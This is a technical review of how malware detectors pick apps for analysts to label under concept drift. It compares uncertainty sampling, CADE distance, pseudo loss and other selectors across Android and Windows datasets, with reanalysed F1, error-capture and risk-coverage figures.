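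When both methods use warm starts, CADE now leads uncertainty sampling in six of the eight comparisons. On APIGraph at 200 labels, it scores 89.99 against 88.53. The largest gap favors uncertainty sampling, which scores 75.52 against CADE's 67.99 on AndroZoo at 400 labels. But the cold-start version of CADE reaches 77.89 there and beats uncertainty sampling, so the better method depends on how the team retrains.

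Warm-start CADE does worse on AndroZoo with 400 labels than with 200, and cold-start CADE does worse with 100 than with 50. More labels should rarely hurt this much, so chance in training probably accounts for much of the drop. In *R+R*, Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024) ran the published code for the hierarchical classifier on the AndroZoo data five times, with the recommended settings and a different random starting point each time. The average F1 was 79.26% in the best run and 68.65% in the worst, a spread of 10.6 points. Every gap between CADE and uncertainty sampling on AndroZoo in the table is smaller than that.

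One cause of the spread is that many apps have exactly the same features. In January 2021, 348 of the 385 malicious apps in the AndroZoo set had the same features, so a classifier gets all of them right or all of them wrong. Alam and colleagues trained five ordinary neural networks without monthly updates. Two of them reached an F1 of about 94% that month, while the other three scored between 21% and 25%. A swing of 72 points in one month moves an 18-month average by 4 points. APIGraph has such months too, but its average covers 66 months, so each one affects it less and the results are steadier.

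Even without the noise, the rebuilt comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the selector, because CADE's classifier receives an embedding from contrastive training on family labels, while the network that uses uncertainty sampling receives raw features. Alam and colleagues ran uncertainty sampling on both an ordinary network and a contrastive one, which allows a rough check of how much the encoder matters. They also removed duplicate apps, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those above. On AndroZoo, the contrastive network was ahead by 3.1 points at 50 labels and 3.5 at 100. On APIGraph, it was level at 50 and 1.3 points behind at 100. The warm version of CADE led on AndroZoo by 4.6 and 6.9 points at those budgets, so its encoder could account for about half of its lead there.

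### Warm starts

Chen and colleagues conclude from these experiments that warm starts work well for deep networks on malware. In their account, when training continues from the old weights, the network already fits the old apps well, so the few newly labelled ones have the largest losses, produce the largest gradients, and influence the next version of the model most.

The explanation is plausible, but the tables support a weaker conclusion than the text draws. Sixteen pairs of results differ only in the retraining method and its tuning, eight for the ordinary network with uncertainty sampling and eight for CADE. Warm starts did better in 11 of them. The average gain was 1.2 points of F1 for uncertainty sampling and 0.6 for CADE, but the differences for CADE on AndroZoo ranged from a gain of 9.7 points to a loss of 9.9. The tables don't include a cold-start version of the hierarchical classifier,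 so they don't show how much warm starts contribute to its performance.

The result also applies only to neural networks. A linear SVM has a single best solution for a given training set, so the starting point doesn't affect it. Teams that use SVMs or decision trees lose nothing by retraining from scratch.

### Credibility as a selector

A third kind of score in the replay comes from Transcendent, Barbero and colleagues' successor to Transcend. They designed it to reject predictions on apps that seem to have drifted and quarantine those apps for an expert, not to choose which apps to label.

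Its main score, credibility, is the share of labelled apps in the predicted class that fit that class at least as badly as the new app does. Transcend computes the same share. For a linear SVM, Barbero and colleagues count apps closer to the boundary as worse fits. Suppose the SVM classifies a new app as benign and places it 0.2 from the boundary. If 30 of 1,000 labelled benign apps lie that close or closer, the app's credibility is 0.03.

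With this measure, selecting by credibility is nearly the same as uncertainty sampling. Among apps with the same predicted class, the one closer to the boundary always has the lower credibility, so both methods rank them in the same order. The rankings can differ only between apps with different predicted classes. Suppose a second app lies 0.2 from the boundary on the malicious side, and 150 of 1,000 labelled malicious apps lie as close. Uncertainty sampling ranks the two apps equally, but credibility selects the first app before the second because its credibility is lower (0.03 against 0.15), as few benign apps are that close to the boundary.

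To choose which apps to label, Chen and colleagues picked those with the lowest credibility. To get a stable value, they split the training data into ten parts, computed each new app's credibility ten times, holding out a different part for comparison each time, and took the median. They also tried multiplying credibility by confidence, which is 1 minus the app's credibility under the opposite label.

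With a linear SVM retrained from scratch on raw features, plain uncertainty sampling scored 0.2 to 1.7 points higher than credibility at all four budgets on both datasets. Adding confidence helped in about half the cases. These are the best-controlled comparisons of selectors in the study because the classifier is the same throughout, and their narrow margins fit the reasoning above.

With 200 labels, credibility did better when Chen and colleagues computed it on the embedding learned with the hierarchical contrastive loss instead of on raw features. On AndroZoo, the SVM's F1 rose from 69.89% to 80.26%, almost level with the 80.51% of the hierarchical classifier with pseudo loss. On APIGraph it rose from 88.22% to 90.17%, but with only 50 labels there, the embedding lowered F1 by 1.5 points. With enough labels, the representation seems to matter far more than the choice between credibility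 and uncertainty.

### Holding the classifier fixed

The most useful part of the study for choosing a selector is an ablation, which swaps a method's components one at a time. It covers only APIGraph at 200 labels a month.

| Classifier | Selector | FNR (%) | FPR (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Uncertainty | 14.07 | 0.86 | 88.47 |
| Hierarchical contrastive | Uncertainty | 11.87 | 0.45 | 91.47 |
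| Hierarchical contrastive | Credibility | 12.27 | 0.53 | 90.99 |
| Hierarchical contrastive | Credibility × confidence | 12.78 | 0.47 | 90.85 |
| Contrastive without hierarchy | Pseudo loss | 11.01 | 0.53 | 91.56 |
| Hierarchical contrastive | Pseudo loss | 9.42 | 0.48 | 92.72 |

The full method gains 4.25 points of F1 over the SVM. Replacing the SVM with the hierarchical classifier, while still choosing labels by uncertainty, gives 3.00 of those points, or about 70% of the gain. Switching the selector from uncertainty to pseudo loss gives the other 1.25.

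The better classifier and the better selector contribute more evenly to reducing missed malware than to raising F1. The classifier lowers the false negative rate by 2.20 points, and selecting with pseudo loss lowers it by another 2.45. In an average month, that means catching about eight more malicious apps with the classifier and another nine with pseudo loss. The classifier accounts for more of the F1 gain because it also cuts false alarms from about 31 a month to 16, while pseudo loss adds about one. A team that cares mostly about missed malware therefore has more reason to change its selector than it would seem from the F1 scores.

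The 1.25-point advantage of pseudo loss over uncertainty is probably real on this dataset, but it is small enough that a few repeated runs could change its size considerably. The ablation gives one figure per method, without repeated runs. Alam and colleagues found that the F1 of the hierarchical classifier on APIGraph varied between random starting points with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.8 points, depending on the set-up.

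Using the same classifier for both methods also shrinks the saving in labels. The full method scored 90.42% with 100 labels a month and 92.72% with 200, so linear interpolation suggests it would match the 91.47% of uncertainty sampling at around 145 labels. By this estimate, pseudo loss saves about a quarter of the labels, whereas the headline comparison with an ordinary network gave an eightfold reduction.

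No row pairs the hierarchical classifier with CADE's distance score. Because pseudo loss is a hybrid, its lead over uncertainty doesn't show what distance would achieve alone. The study compared CADE's score with uncertainty on the same classifier only in the SVM test, where CADE's score lost every time. Neither table includes random selection, so they don't show whether the original CADE chose better apps than random selection would have.

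### The Mecor ransomware

Averages over 66 months hide the effect of a new malware family, such as the one Chen and colleagues examine in June 2014. That month, the F1 of the SVM with uncertainty sampling fell to 0.79, and that of the hierarchical classifier with pseudo loss fell to 0.83. Each missed more than 28% of the month's malicious apps. Of the missed apps, 47% belonged to Mecor, a new ransomware family that demands payment from its victims. Both classifiers labelled every Mecor app benign.

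Pseudo loss selected Mecor apps for labelling in June, July and October. By July, the hierarchical classifier's F1 had returned to 0.94. Uncertainty sampling selected no Mecor apps, and the SVM's F1 stayed low for the rest of the year.

The SVM's selector picked 200 apps a month and still missed the whole Mecor family, so each month the SVM must have been less certain about at least 200 other apps. It was therefore wrong about Mecor with some confidence, and uncertainty sampling is worst at finding errors of that kind. The hierarchical classifier was equally wrong in June, but its selector still found the family, presumably because the Mecor apps were far from their benign neighbours in the embedding or had both benign and malicious neighbours. Chen and colleagues don't report which part of the pseudo loss was high.

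The Mecor case doesn't isolate the effect of the selector, because the two systems also use different classifiers. The study doesn't track Mecor in the ablation's version that uses uncertainty sampling with the hierarchical classifier. That version might have found Mecor too, since its probabilities come from the embedding. Mecor is also only one family, picked because it caused the most misses in a bad month. But the case does offer a mechanism for the ablation's result that pseudo loss mostly reduces missed malware. Over the whole test period, the SVM with uncertainty sampling missed more than 20% of malware in nine months, mainly in 2014 and 2015.

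Chen and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit a selector that reliably picks out strange apps by submitting examples designed to be selected. This could gradually shift the classifier's boundary even if analysts label every example correctly.

### Re-runs on the same apps

Two groups have since reexamined the same data. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, reproduced the published results using the released code, then deleted every test app whose features exactly matched those of a training app, since a model can classify such an app by memorizing the training data. They argue that the remaining apps are a better test because a simple signature could catch malware that analysts already know. Deleting apps changes the share of malware in the test set, which affects F1, so they also compared balanced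 accuracy, the average of the shares of malicious and benign apps classified correctly.

All the methods did worse on average after the deletion. The contrastive method still did best on both datasets, but by a considerably smaller margin on one of them.

Alam and colleagues reached a less favourable result because they also retuned the competing classifiers. They removed duplicate apps, which made up about half of each training set, and duplicates within each test month. They then gave every type of classifier the same number of tuning trials. These are the average F1 scores over five runs, in percent.

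| Classifier and selector | AndroZoo, 50 labels | AndroZoo, 100 labels | APIGraph, 50 labels | APIGraph, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, uncertainty | 67.9 | 70.2 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Contrastive network, uncertainty | 71.0 | 73.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| Hierarchical contrastive classifier, pseudo loss | 73.5 | 75.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| XGBoost, uncertainty | 82.2 | 82.5 | 88.7 | 90.4 |

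XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. With plain uncertainty sampling, it beat the hierarchical classifier by about 7 to 9 points on AndroZoo and by 2 to 3 on APIGraph. Chen and colleagues had included boosted trees among their baselines but got an F1 of only 61% on AndroZoo at 50 labels. They had tried at most 100 trees, and Alam and colleagues found that using up to 400 helped significantly.

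The re-run is consistent with the finding that pseudo loss is a good selector for a contrastive network. The hierarchical classifier with pseudo loss stayed 1.4 to 2.5 points ahead of the contrastive network with uncertainty sampling, though this gap reflects the selector, the hierarchy and the extra family labels together. But pseudo loss needs a contrastive encoder, which XGBoost lacks. Using this selector therefore means using a classifier that, on these two datasets and at these budgets, did worse than well-tuned trees with the simplest form of uncertainty sampling.

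Both datasets may also be easy tests. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, found that under monthly updates, monthly F1 showed no downward trend on either dataset, but a severe one on a newer dataset. *SEED* (2026) likewise reports that CADE is competitive on APIGraph but performs poorly on other data. Haque and colleagues report an F1 of 43% on LAMDA, which covers 12 years, for the method that scored 92% on APIGraph.

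## Repeated trials on longer records and other software

Every direct comparison of the two selectors so far used Android apps, so the contrastive methods may have done better because of something peculiar to those apps. BODMAS, a dataset of Windows programs from the security company Blue Hexagon, allows a first check. It contains 57,293 malicious files that arrived between August 2019 and September 2020, and 77,142 benign ones. About 43% of its files are malicious, compared with 10% in the Android datasets.

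### Two contrastive methods on Windows files

*SEED* trains detectors on the first five months of BODMAS and tests them on seven new months, with a fixed number of new labels in each. It scores them by the area under the precision–recall curve for malware, which covers all possible thresholds, averaged over the new months. CADE uses labels for every file from the first five months. Chen and colleagues' hierarchical contrastive method runs once with all those early labels and once with a random 20% of them. SEED, the study's own method, always uses 20%.

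| Labels a month | CADE | Hierarchical, all early labels | Hierarchical, 20% | SEED, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.654 | 0.784 | 0.532 | 0.793 |
| 150 | 0.654 | 0.804 | 0.521 | 0.782 |
| 200 | 0.521 | 0.802 | 0.552 | 0.777 |
| 250 | 0.654 | 0.772 | 0.571 | 0.810 |

When the hierarchical method has only 20% of the early labels, CADE beats it at 50, 150 and 250 labels a month and, according to the study, at 100, but loses to it at 200. These wins mean little, because CADE had five times as many early labels. CADE's score is also the same to three decimals at three budgets, with no variation between runs, and its score for benign files is 0.845 at all three.

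A broken classifier that gives every file the same score would produce this pattern. If a share p of the test files is malicious, the study's way of computing the area gives such a classifier (1 + p)/2 for malware and (2 − p)/2 for benign files, which always add up to 1.5. CADE's two figures add up to 1.499. They imply a p of 31%, which is lower than BODMAS's overall 43%, so the explanation isn't certain. But CADE also scored exactly the same with 250 labels a month as with 50, which is unlikely if it was learning from them.

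Comparing the two versions of the hierarchical method is more useful. The version given a fifth of the early labels scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower at the budgets in the table. The contrastive loss needs labels to identify which pairs of files are similar. At 100 labels a month, the same cut in early labels lowered the score by 0.10 on AndroZoo and by only 0.01 on APIGraph. The study's explanation is that APIGraph's features group API calls by meaning, so new variants still resemble their families even when labels are few.

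SEED selects the new files nearest to its labelled data, which is the opposite of CADE's rule. It measures each new file's average distance to the labelled benign files and to the labelled malicious ones, and picks half of its selection by each distance. This worked better than picking the farthest files. Most of those turned out to be benign, and the detector became biased towards the benign class and did worse in later months. This is probably because benign software drifts too and there is more of it, so most of the farthest files in a pool are harmless.

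Haque and colleagues also compared CADE and the hierarchical method on EMBER, a larger set of Windows files. After two months of training and 50 labels a month for the next ten months, CADE reached an F1 of 85.4% and the hierarchical method 83.4%. With 400 labels a month, they reached 86.0% and 84.3%. The hierarchical method missed less malware, but it wrongly flagged 17% to 19% of benign files, compared with about 4% for CADE. The hierarchical method had easily beaten CADE on the Android sets, so which method does better depends on the data.

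### Uncertainty against random picks

Neither Windows trial included uncertainty sampling. Minnei and colleagues tested its three forms (least confidence, margin and entropy) on EMBER, along with four other selectors, none of them contrastive. They used 1.5 million files from 2017 and 2018 in monthly batches, and retrained a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. They repeated the test with both a random forest and a linear SVM on ELSA, a set of 137,500 Android apps from January 2020 to June 2022 in ten quarterly batches. On ELSA they added an eighth selector, which retrains the model for every candidate and was too slow for EMBER. The labelling budget was a fixed share of each batch, from 1% to 10%.

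BADGE, which combines uncertainty with variety, was the best selector overall. For each file, it computes how training on that file would change the model if the predicted label were correct. In a linear model, this change is the file's feature vector x multiplied by the gap between the predicted probability and 1. A file predicted malicious with probability 0.60 gets 0.40x, while one at 0.99 gets 0.01x. BADGE then picks files one at a time, favouring those whose change vectors are far from the ones already picked. Confident files have short vectors that are close together near zero, so BADGE rarely picks more than a few of them. An exact copy of a file already picked is at distance zero, so it can't be selected.

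CLUE, another mixture, clusters the pool, weighting each file by its uncertainty, and picks the files nearest the cluster centres. CoreSet uses only distance, here between raw features. The table gives F1 in percent at a decision threshold that falsely flags 1% of benign files. The ELSA figures are for the SVM.

| Selector | EMBER, 1% | EMBER, 2% | EMBER, 10% | ELSA, 1% | ELSA, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
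| No retraining | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Random | 76.7 | 81.4 | 86.5 | 78.5 | 81.6 |
| Least confidence | 69.0 | 71.4 | 89.6 | 80.9 | 85.5 |
| CoreSet | 64.8 | 64.8 | 82.1 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| CLUE | 71.3 | 76.8 | 87.6 | 82.6 | 85.6 |
| BADGE | 78.3 | 81.9 | 90.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 |
| Every file labelled | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 85.4 | 85.4 |

On EMBER, uncertainty sampling scored 8 to 10 points lower than random selection at the two smallest budgets and 3 points higher at the largest. This fits the theory that uncertain examples are a poor choice when labels are few, although the labels weren't few in absolute terms, since 1% of a month's batch is about 600 files if the files are spread evenly over the two years. Minnei and colleagues suggest that at small budgets some selectors pick an unrepresentative batch made up mostly of outliers or of one class. Near-copies could add to the problem,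 and BADGE, which avoids them, did no worse than random selection.

CoreSet did worse than random selection on EMBER at every budget, and at the 1% and 2% budgets it did worse than not retraining the detector at all. So distance between raw features was a poor way to choose examples here, as expected from the argument about irrelevant features. The result doesn't show how well distance in a contrastive embedding would have worked.

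The study also happens to show how much scores vary by chance. The three forms of uncertainty sampling are equivalent with two classes, so any difference between their results must come from the random forest's randomness or from ties. On ELSA at 1%, the forest scored 78.5 with least confidence, 78.4 with entropy and 76.3 with margin. A two-point gap between any two selectors in that column is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

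### What "up to 90%" refers to

Minnei and colleagues state that combining selection with pseudo-labels can cut labelling costs by up to 90% while performing comparably to labelling everything. The figure comes from the 10% budget, where selection achieves this without pseudo-labels. BADGE scored 86.3 with the SVM on ELSA, slightly above the 85.4 from labelling every app. It ended about one point below full labelling on EMBER and about two points below with the forest on ELSA.

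Comparison with random selection shows how much of this is due to the selector. On EMBER, labelling everything gained 25.1 points over no retraining, labelling a random tenth gained 20.2, and labelling a tenth chosen by BADGE gained 24.0. With the SVM on ELSA, labelling everything gained only 5.4 points, while random selection gained 1.6 and least confidence gained the full 5.4. At this budget, the choice of selector therefore accounted for a much larger share of the gain on the Android data than on the Windows data.

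The saving is also relative to labelling the whole stream, which no team does. Labelling a tenth of EMBER means reviewing about 6,000 files a month, more than twice what 80 reviews a day would cover.

### Adding pseudo-labels

One of the study's two pseudo-labelling rules uses the same confidence threshold for both classes, so it mostly adds benign files when most of the pool is benign. The other sets a separate threshold for malware. Without new human labels, neither rule ever did better than leaving the detector unchanged. On EMBER, F1 fell from 66.3 to about 60 when the detector trained on its own labels for 10% of each batch, and to 56 when it did so for 80%. The detector's mistakes on drifted files went into its training data, and the next version learned them.

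The order of steps matters when combining the two techniques. Minnei and colleagues first spend the labelling budget on selected files and retrain, then use the improved detector to label some of the rest. With BADGE and a labelling budget of 1% on ELSA and 2% on EMBER, this did better than BADGE alone, although it was slightly worse in some months on EMBER. The best results used pseudo-labels for only 10% to 20% of each batch, and the benefit shrank as the labelling budget grew. They show only the rule and pseudo-label budget that scored highest on the evaluation data, which makes the combination look better than it should.

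Better pseudo-labels may give better results. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) found in *ADAPT* that detectors give lower probabilities to malware than to benign apps as drift proceeds, so a single threshold excludes malware in particular. ADAPT uses a separate threshold for each class and adjusts it to the current data. It also trains on blends of two examples and their labels (mixup), which makes a model's confidence match its accuracy more closely. It did better than other semi-supervised methods on two Android datasets, two Windows datasets and one of PDF files. With analyst labels added, it also beat the earlier best results on Android at the same budget. This last result doesn't show that one selector is better than another, because ADAPT also changes the training.

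### Twelve years of Android apps

LAMDA, the longest record, has just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. Haque and colleagues ran seven systems on it, and on about 119,000 of its apps described by MaMaDroid's features, which summarise the order of an app's API calls. Their own system, CITADEL, pairs a selector with pseudo-labels. The network predicts a label for each unlabelled app from a lightly altered copy. If it gives that label a probability of at least 0.95, it then trains to give the same label to a more heavily altered copy. Each feature is flipped between 0 and 1 with a probability of 1% in the light copy and 5% in the heavy one, an average of about 12 and 58 flips among APIGraph's 1,159 features. On APIGraph, these flips raised F1 from 90.2% to 93.5%.

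The selector adds up three scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the month's pool:

score = (1 − margin) + distance + (1 − confidence).

Distance is measured from an app to its nearest labelled neighbour in the network's last hidden layer. With two classes, margin and confidence are identical after rescaling, so the formula becomes 2 × uncertainty + distance. The most distant app in the pool scores 1 if its uncertainty is the lowest in the pool, the same as an app with a distance of 0 and an uncertainty halfway up the scale. A single extreme outlier also sets the top of the distance scale, which pushes every other app's distance towards 0.

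These are the F1 scores, in percent, at 400 labels a month. Haque and colleagues added uncertainty sampling to MORSE, an earlier semi-supervised method designed to handle wrong labels.

| System | APIGraph | AndroZoo | MaMaDroid | LAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, uncertainty | 88.9 | 70.7 | 22.7 | 38.4 |
| CADE | 89.1 | 60.1 | 28.0 | 45.4 |
| Hierarchical contrastive, pseudo loss | 92.4 | 75.5 | 30.0 | 43.0 |
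| MORSE, uncertainty | 90.6 | 78.4 | 36.0 | 64.5 |
| CITADEL | 93.5 | 82.7 | 44.9 | 77.7 |

The hierarchical method's lead on APIGraph doesn't carry over to the longer records. On LAMDA, it scored 21 points lower than a semi-supervised network with plain uncertainty sampling. The yearly counts show that from 2017 onwards it missed no malware because it flagged nearly every app. It wrongly flagged 90% of benign apps on average.

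Three very different classifiers failed in the same way, which suggests a shared cause in the data or in how the baselines were set up, and the selector is probably not responsible. The SVM with uncertainty sampling wrongly flagged 92% of benign apps, as did boosted trees. The SVM's false positive rate also rose from 88% with 50 labels a month to 92% with 400, although correct labels for misclassified benign apps should have lowered it. Haque and colleagues attribute the failures to drift. Settings could also matter, since boosted trees did much better on AndroZoo after Alam and colleagues retuned them.

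CITADEL leads the next-best system by 1.1 points on APIGraph, 4.3 on AndroZoo, 8.9 on MaMaDroid and 13.2 on LAMDA. The paper's abstract gives these leads as "over" 1, 3, 7 and 14 points.

| Selector, 400 labels a month | APIGraph | MaMaDroid | LAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 67.2 | 26.2 | 30.9 |
| Random | 79.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| Margin alone | 92.3 | 42.7 | 75.7 |
| Distance alone | 92.1 | 43.1 | 75.3 |
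| All three scores | 93.0 | 44.6 | 77.0 |
| All three scores, contrastive loss added | 93.5 | 44.9 | 77.7 |

With the same network, uncertainty and distance are within half a point of each other on all three datasets, and both are far ahead of random selection. Adding them together gains 0.7 to 1.5 points over the better of the two. The contrastive loss is used only in the last row, where it adds 0.3 to 0.7 points. Distance can evidently be used to select examples in the embedding of a network without contrastive training, at least when that network also learns from pseudo-labels.

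MORSE and CITADEL's margin-only version both select by uncertainty, so the 11-point gap between them on LAMDA comes from differences in training. The combined selector and the contrastive loss account for the other 2 points of CITADEL's 13-point lead over MORSE.

A version that selected only apps with confidence below 75% did much worse than margin, with 85.1% on APIGraph and 69.1% on LAMDA. The cut-off must be responsible, since confidence and margin rank apps alike. It may have left part of the labeling budget unused in months when few apps fell below it.

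CITADEL's "40% labeled samples" refers to the share of the first year's training apps that had labels. The monthly labelling budget was the same for every system. On APIGraph, labelling more of the first year's apps barely changed F1, which was 93.0% with a tenth of them labelled and 93.5% with nine tenths. Wrong labels lowered F1 more, from 93.5% to 87.8% when 20% of the labels were flipped at random.

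### Three selectors on one embedding

CITADEL's ablation compares selectors without contrastive training. In *ALPHA* (2026), Han, Wang and colleagues compare selectors on Chen and colleagues' contrastive embedding, with five runs of each method on the APIGraph and AndroZoo data. They measured about 2.4 times as much drift in AndroZoo as in APIGraph, so they made the APIGraph test harder by updating the detector once a year instead of once a month.

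Their own selector starts from a theorem that bounds a classifier's expected error on new data:

test error ≤ 2η + d + 2β√e + R.

η is the share of new apps that lie outside the region the training data cover, and d is how often two plausible versions of the classifier disagree on a new app. β measures how differently the old and new data are spread over the region they share, e is how often two versions are both wrong on the training data, and R is a correction that shrinks with more data. ALPHA has one step for each of η, d and β. It first labels representatives of the apps in sparsely covered regions, then labels the apps with the most disagreement, and finally gives more weight to training apps that resemble the new ones. The second step is a form of uncertainty sampling, because if a share q of the plausible classifiers call an app malicious, two of them disagree with probability 2q(1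 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5. ALPHA uses a validation period to choose how to split the labeling budget between the first two steps.

| F1 on the contrastive embedding (%) | Uncertainty | Pseudo loss | ALPHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo, 50 labels | 68.4 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| AndroZoo, 200 labels | 73.0 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| APIGraph monthly, 200 labels | 91.1 | 91.5 | 90.9 |
| APIGraph yearly, 50 labels | 70.0 | 72.9 | 72.1 |
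| APIGraph yearly, 200 labels | 76.9 | 77.3 | 79.5 |

On this embedding, pseudo loss led uncertainty sampling by less than 3 points in every setting and by less than 1 point in most. The standard deviations for uncertainty sampling on AndroZoo and on the yearly data were mostly 2 to 4 points. Chen and colleagues measured a lead of 1.25 points on APIGraph at 200 labels. In the repeat, the lead was 0.3 points, although pseudo loss ran with its own classifier and uncertainty sampling with an SVM, so the selector wasn't the only difference.

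The choice of embedding affected F1 more than the choice of selector. With uncertainty sampling, switching from Drebin features to the contrastive embedding raised F1 on AndroZoo by 14 to 16 points. Much of this gain may come from a weak baseline, because Han and colleagues had compressed the Drebin features to 500 numbers. At 200 labels their SVM scored 57.6%, while those of Haque and colleagues and Chen and colleagues scored 63.5% and 70.2%. With monthly updates on APIGraph, the embedding raised F1 by 0.3 to 2.8 points. With yearly updates it lowered F1 by 2 to 6 points, which Han and colleagues attribute to contrastive embeddings handling gradual drift better than abrupt change.

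ALPHA's headline gain of 15.4% to 22.8% over uncertainty sampling was measured against the same weak baseline. This is a relative gain on AndroZoo with the compressed features, equal to 9 to 13 points of F1. It also depends on the weighting step, which changes training rather than selection. Without that step, ALPHA scored 55.0% at 200 labels, lower than plain uncertainty sampling. With it, removing the novelty labels lowered the score by about 5 points at 200 labels and 11 at 50, so labels for unfamiliar apps did help there.

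With the contrastive embedding, removing the novelty step lowered performance by only 1 to 2 points on AndroZoo. On yearly APIGraph with 200 or 400 labels, the budget split chosen on the validation period allocated nothing to novelty, so ALPHA selected every example by disagreement.

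## Whether the scores find the classifier's errors

F1 after retraining depends on the network, its loss and its training schedule as well as on the selector, so it only indirectly shows what a score picks out. Herzog and colleagues looked at the scores more directly with AURORA, a set of measures they expanded in 2026. They saved two contrastive classifiers' predictions for every app, then ranked the same predictions twice, by a distance-based score and by maximum softmax probability (MSP). Since the predictions are identical, any difference comes from the score. AURORA measures how many of the classifier's mistakes rank at the top of each score's list, where an analyst would look.

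The main test uses Hypercube, an Android dataset that Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) released with *Beyond the TESSERACT*. Herzog and colleagues used the VTT2 version, which counts an app as malware if at least two of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flag it and leaves out apps flagged by exactly one. The classifiers trained on 67,953 apps from 2021, then classified 157,012 apps from 2022 to 2024, receiving 400 new labels a month. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 and are averaged over five runs.

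### Error capture and the risk-coverage curve

Error capture is the share of a month's wrong predictions that fall among the B top-ranked apps, where B is the labelling budget. In a month with n apps, random selection captures B/n of the errors on average. For 400 labels on Hypercube, this is 11.7%.

Unlike capture, which depends only on which errors are in the top B, the risk-coverage curve describes the whole ranking. It plots risk against coverage when a team accepts only the least uncertain predictions. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. With a good score, risk is low at small coverage and rises to the classifier's overall error rate at 100% coverage.

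The table gives the risk at each level of coverage for five predictions, two of them wrong. Score A ranks them, from most to least certain, as right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Score B ranks them as wrong, right, right, right, wrong. The last column gives the risk when every correct prediction is ranked ahead of every error.

| Coverage | Risk, score A | Risk, score B | Risk, perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
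| 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 19.7% | 49.7% | 13.0% |

With a budget of two labels, each score finds one of the two errors. But score B ranks a wrong prediction as the most certain, so that error raises its risk at every level of coverage. The area under the curve is the average risk. Subtracting the area for a perfect ordering leaves the excess area, which is 6.7 for score A and 36.7 for score B on the scale of 100 that Herzog and colleagues use.

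The excess area still depends on how many errors the classifier makes, so it is most reliable for comparing two scores on the same predictions.

### Two pairs of scores

The first classifier, CADE, combines a contrastive autoencoder with a small separate network that predicts benign or malicious. Its two scores are the smallest normalised distance to a known group and the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The second classifier is an adaptation of Chen and colleagues' contrastive classifier, and its scores are pseudo loss and MSP.

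| Hypercube, 400 labels a month | CADE, distance | CADE, MSP | Contrastive, pseudo loss | Contrastive, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all predictions | 38.3% | 38.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Errors captured | 18.0% | 21.4% | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| Excess area (× 100) | 8.20 | 7.04 | 7.12 | 5.36 |

MSP captured more errors in both pairs and had the smaller excess area. The gap was 3.4 points for CADE and 10.2 points for the other classifier. All four scores did better than random selection.

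The typical error rate in Herzog and colleagues' tests was 8.1%, which would mean about 275 errors in a month of 3,400 apps. A random batch of 400 apps would contain 32 of them. A batch chosen by CADE's distance would contain about 50, compared with 59 for MSP. Pseudo loss would find 47, compared with 75 for MSP on the same predictions. The best of the sixteen combinations of classifier and score, a detector trained by reinforcement learning and ranked by its own confidence, captured 30.6% of the errors, or about 84. Even with that combination, more than 300 of the 400 labels would go to apps that the classifier already gets right.

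Better scores cannot remove all of the shortfall. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, split the gap between a real ranking and a perfect one into five sources. Faulty ranking is one, and others include label noise, a model too weak for the task, and a shift in the data. Hypercube may have label noise, because an app that two engines flag may be harmless. If the classifier calls such an app benign, the test counts an error that no score based on the app's features could be expected to find.

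At smaller budgets, MSP still captured more errors than CADE's distance or pseudo loss, but the order across the whole ranking was less clear. With 50 labels a month, MSP captured 6.0% of errors against 4.5% for CADE's distance, and 5.9% against 4.3% for pseudo loss. Random selection would capture 1.5%. But the excess area at that budget was slightly smaller for pseudo loss (6.56) than for MSP (6.88), and at 100 labels the two were level. MSP did better than pseudo loss across the full ranking only at 200 labels and above.

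CADE's distance did worst on the predictions it ranked as safest. If a team accepted only the safest-ranked 1%, 16.8% of them would be wrong, about twice the 8.1% expected from random acceptance. The error rate among accepted predictions stayed above the random level until the team accepted about 35% of all predictions. On the same predictions, MSP's error rate at 1% acceptance was 9.5%, also no better than random. The reinforcement-learning detector captured the most errors overall, but its error rate at 1% acceptance was 13.0%. A score that works well for choosing examples to label can therefore be bad for deciding which predictions need no check.

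### Why errors can sit near a class centre

CADE gives an app a low score when the app lies at a typical distance from the centre of any known group, regardless of the classifier's prediction. An app in the middle of a known malware family therefore gets a low score even if the classifier wrongly labels it benign, and even if the classifier is uncertain about that label. Pseudo loss avoids this problem because it gives a higher score to an app whose neighbours have a different label from the prediction.

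Herzog and colleagues' grouping of the training apps may add to the problem. They gave CADE one group for benign apps, one for each malware family, and one for all malware without a family name. This last group is probably widely spread, so its large MAD would make many unrelated apps look familiar.

These features could explain why the distance-ranked "safe" apps are worse than a random sample. An F1 of 38% means that the classifier's missed malware and false alarms together outnumber its correct detections. Apps that look typical of a malware group are therefore much more likely to be misclassified than typical benign apps, but CADE ranks both as equally safe. A modest share of such apps at the top of the list would be enough to double the error rate there.

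An embedding can also place unfamiliar apps inside a familiar region, as happened to about half of the admogo apps in Chen and colleagues' plot. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show the same thing with pictures in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by their distance from the three classes. A dog picture scored higher than a familiar picture 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, because training did not require the network to learn the features that separate cats from dogs.

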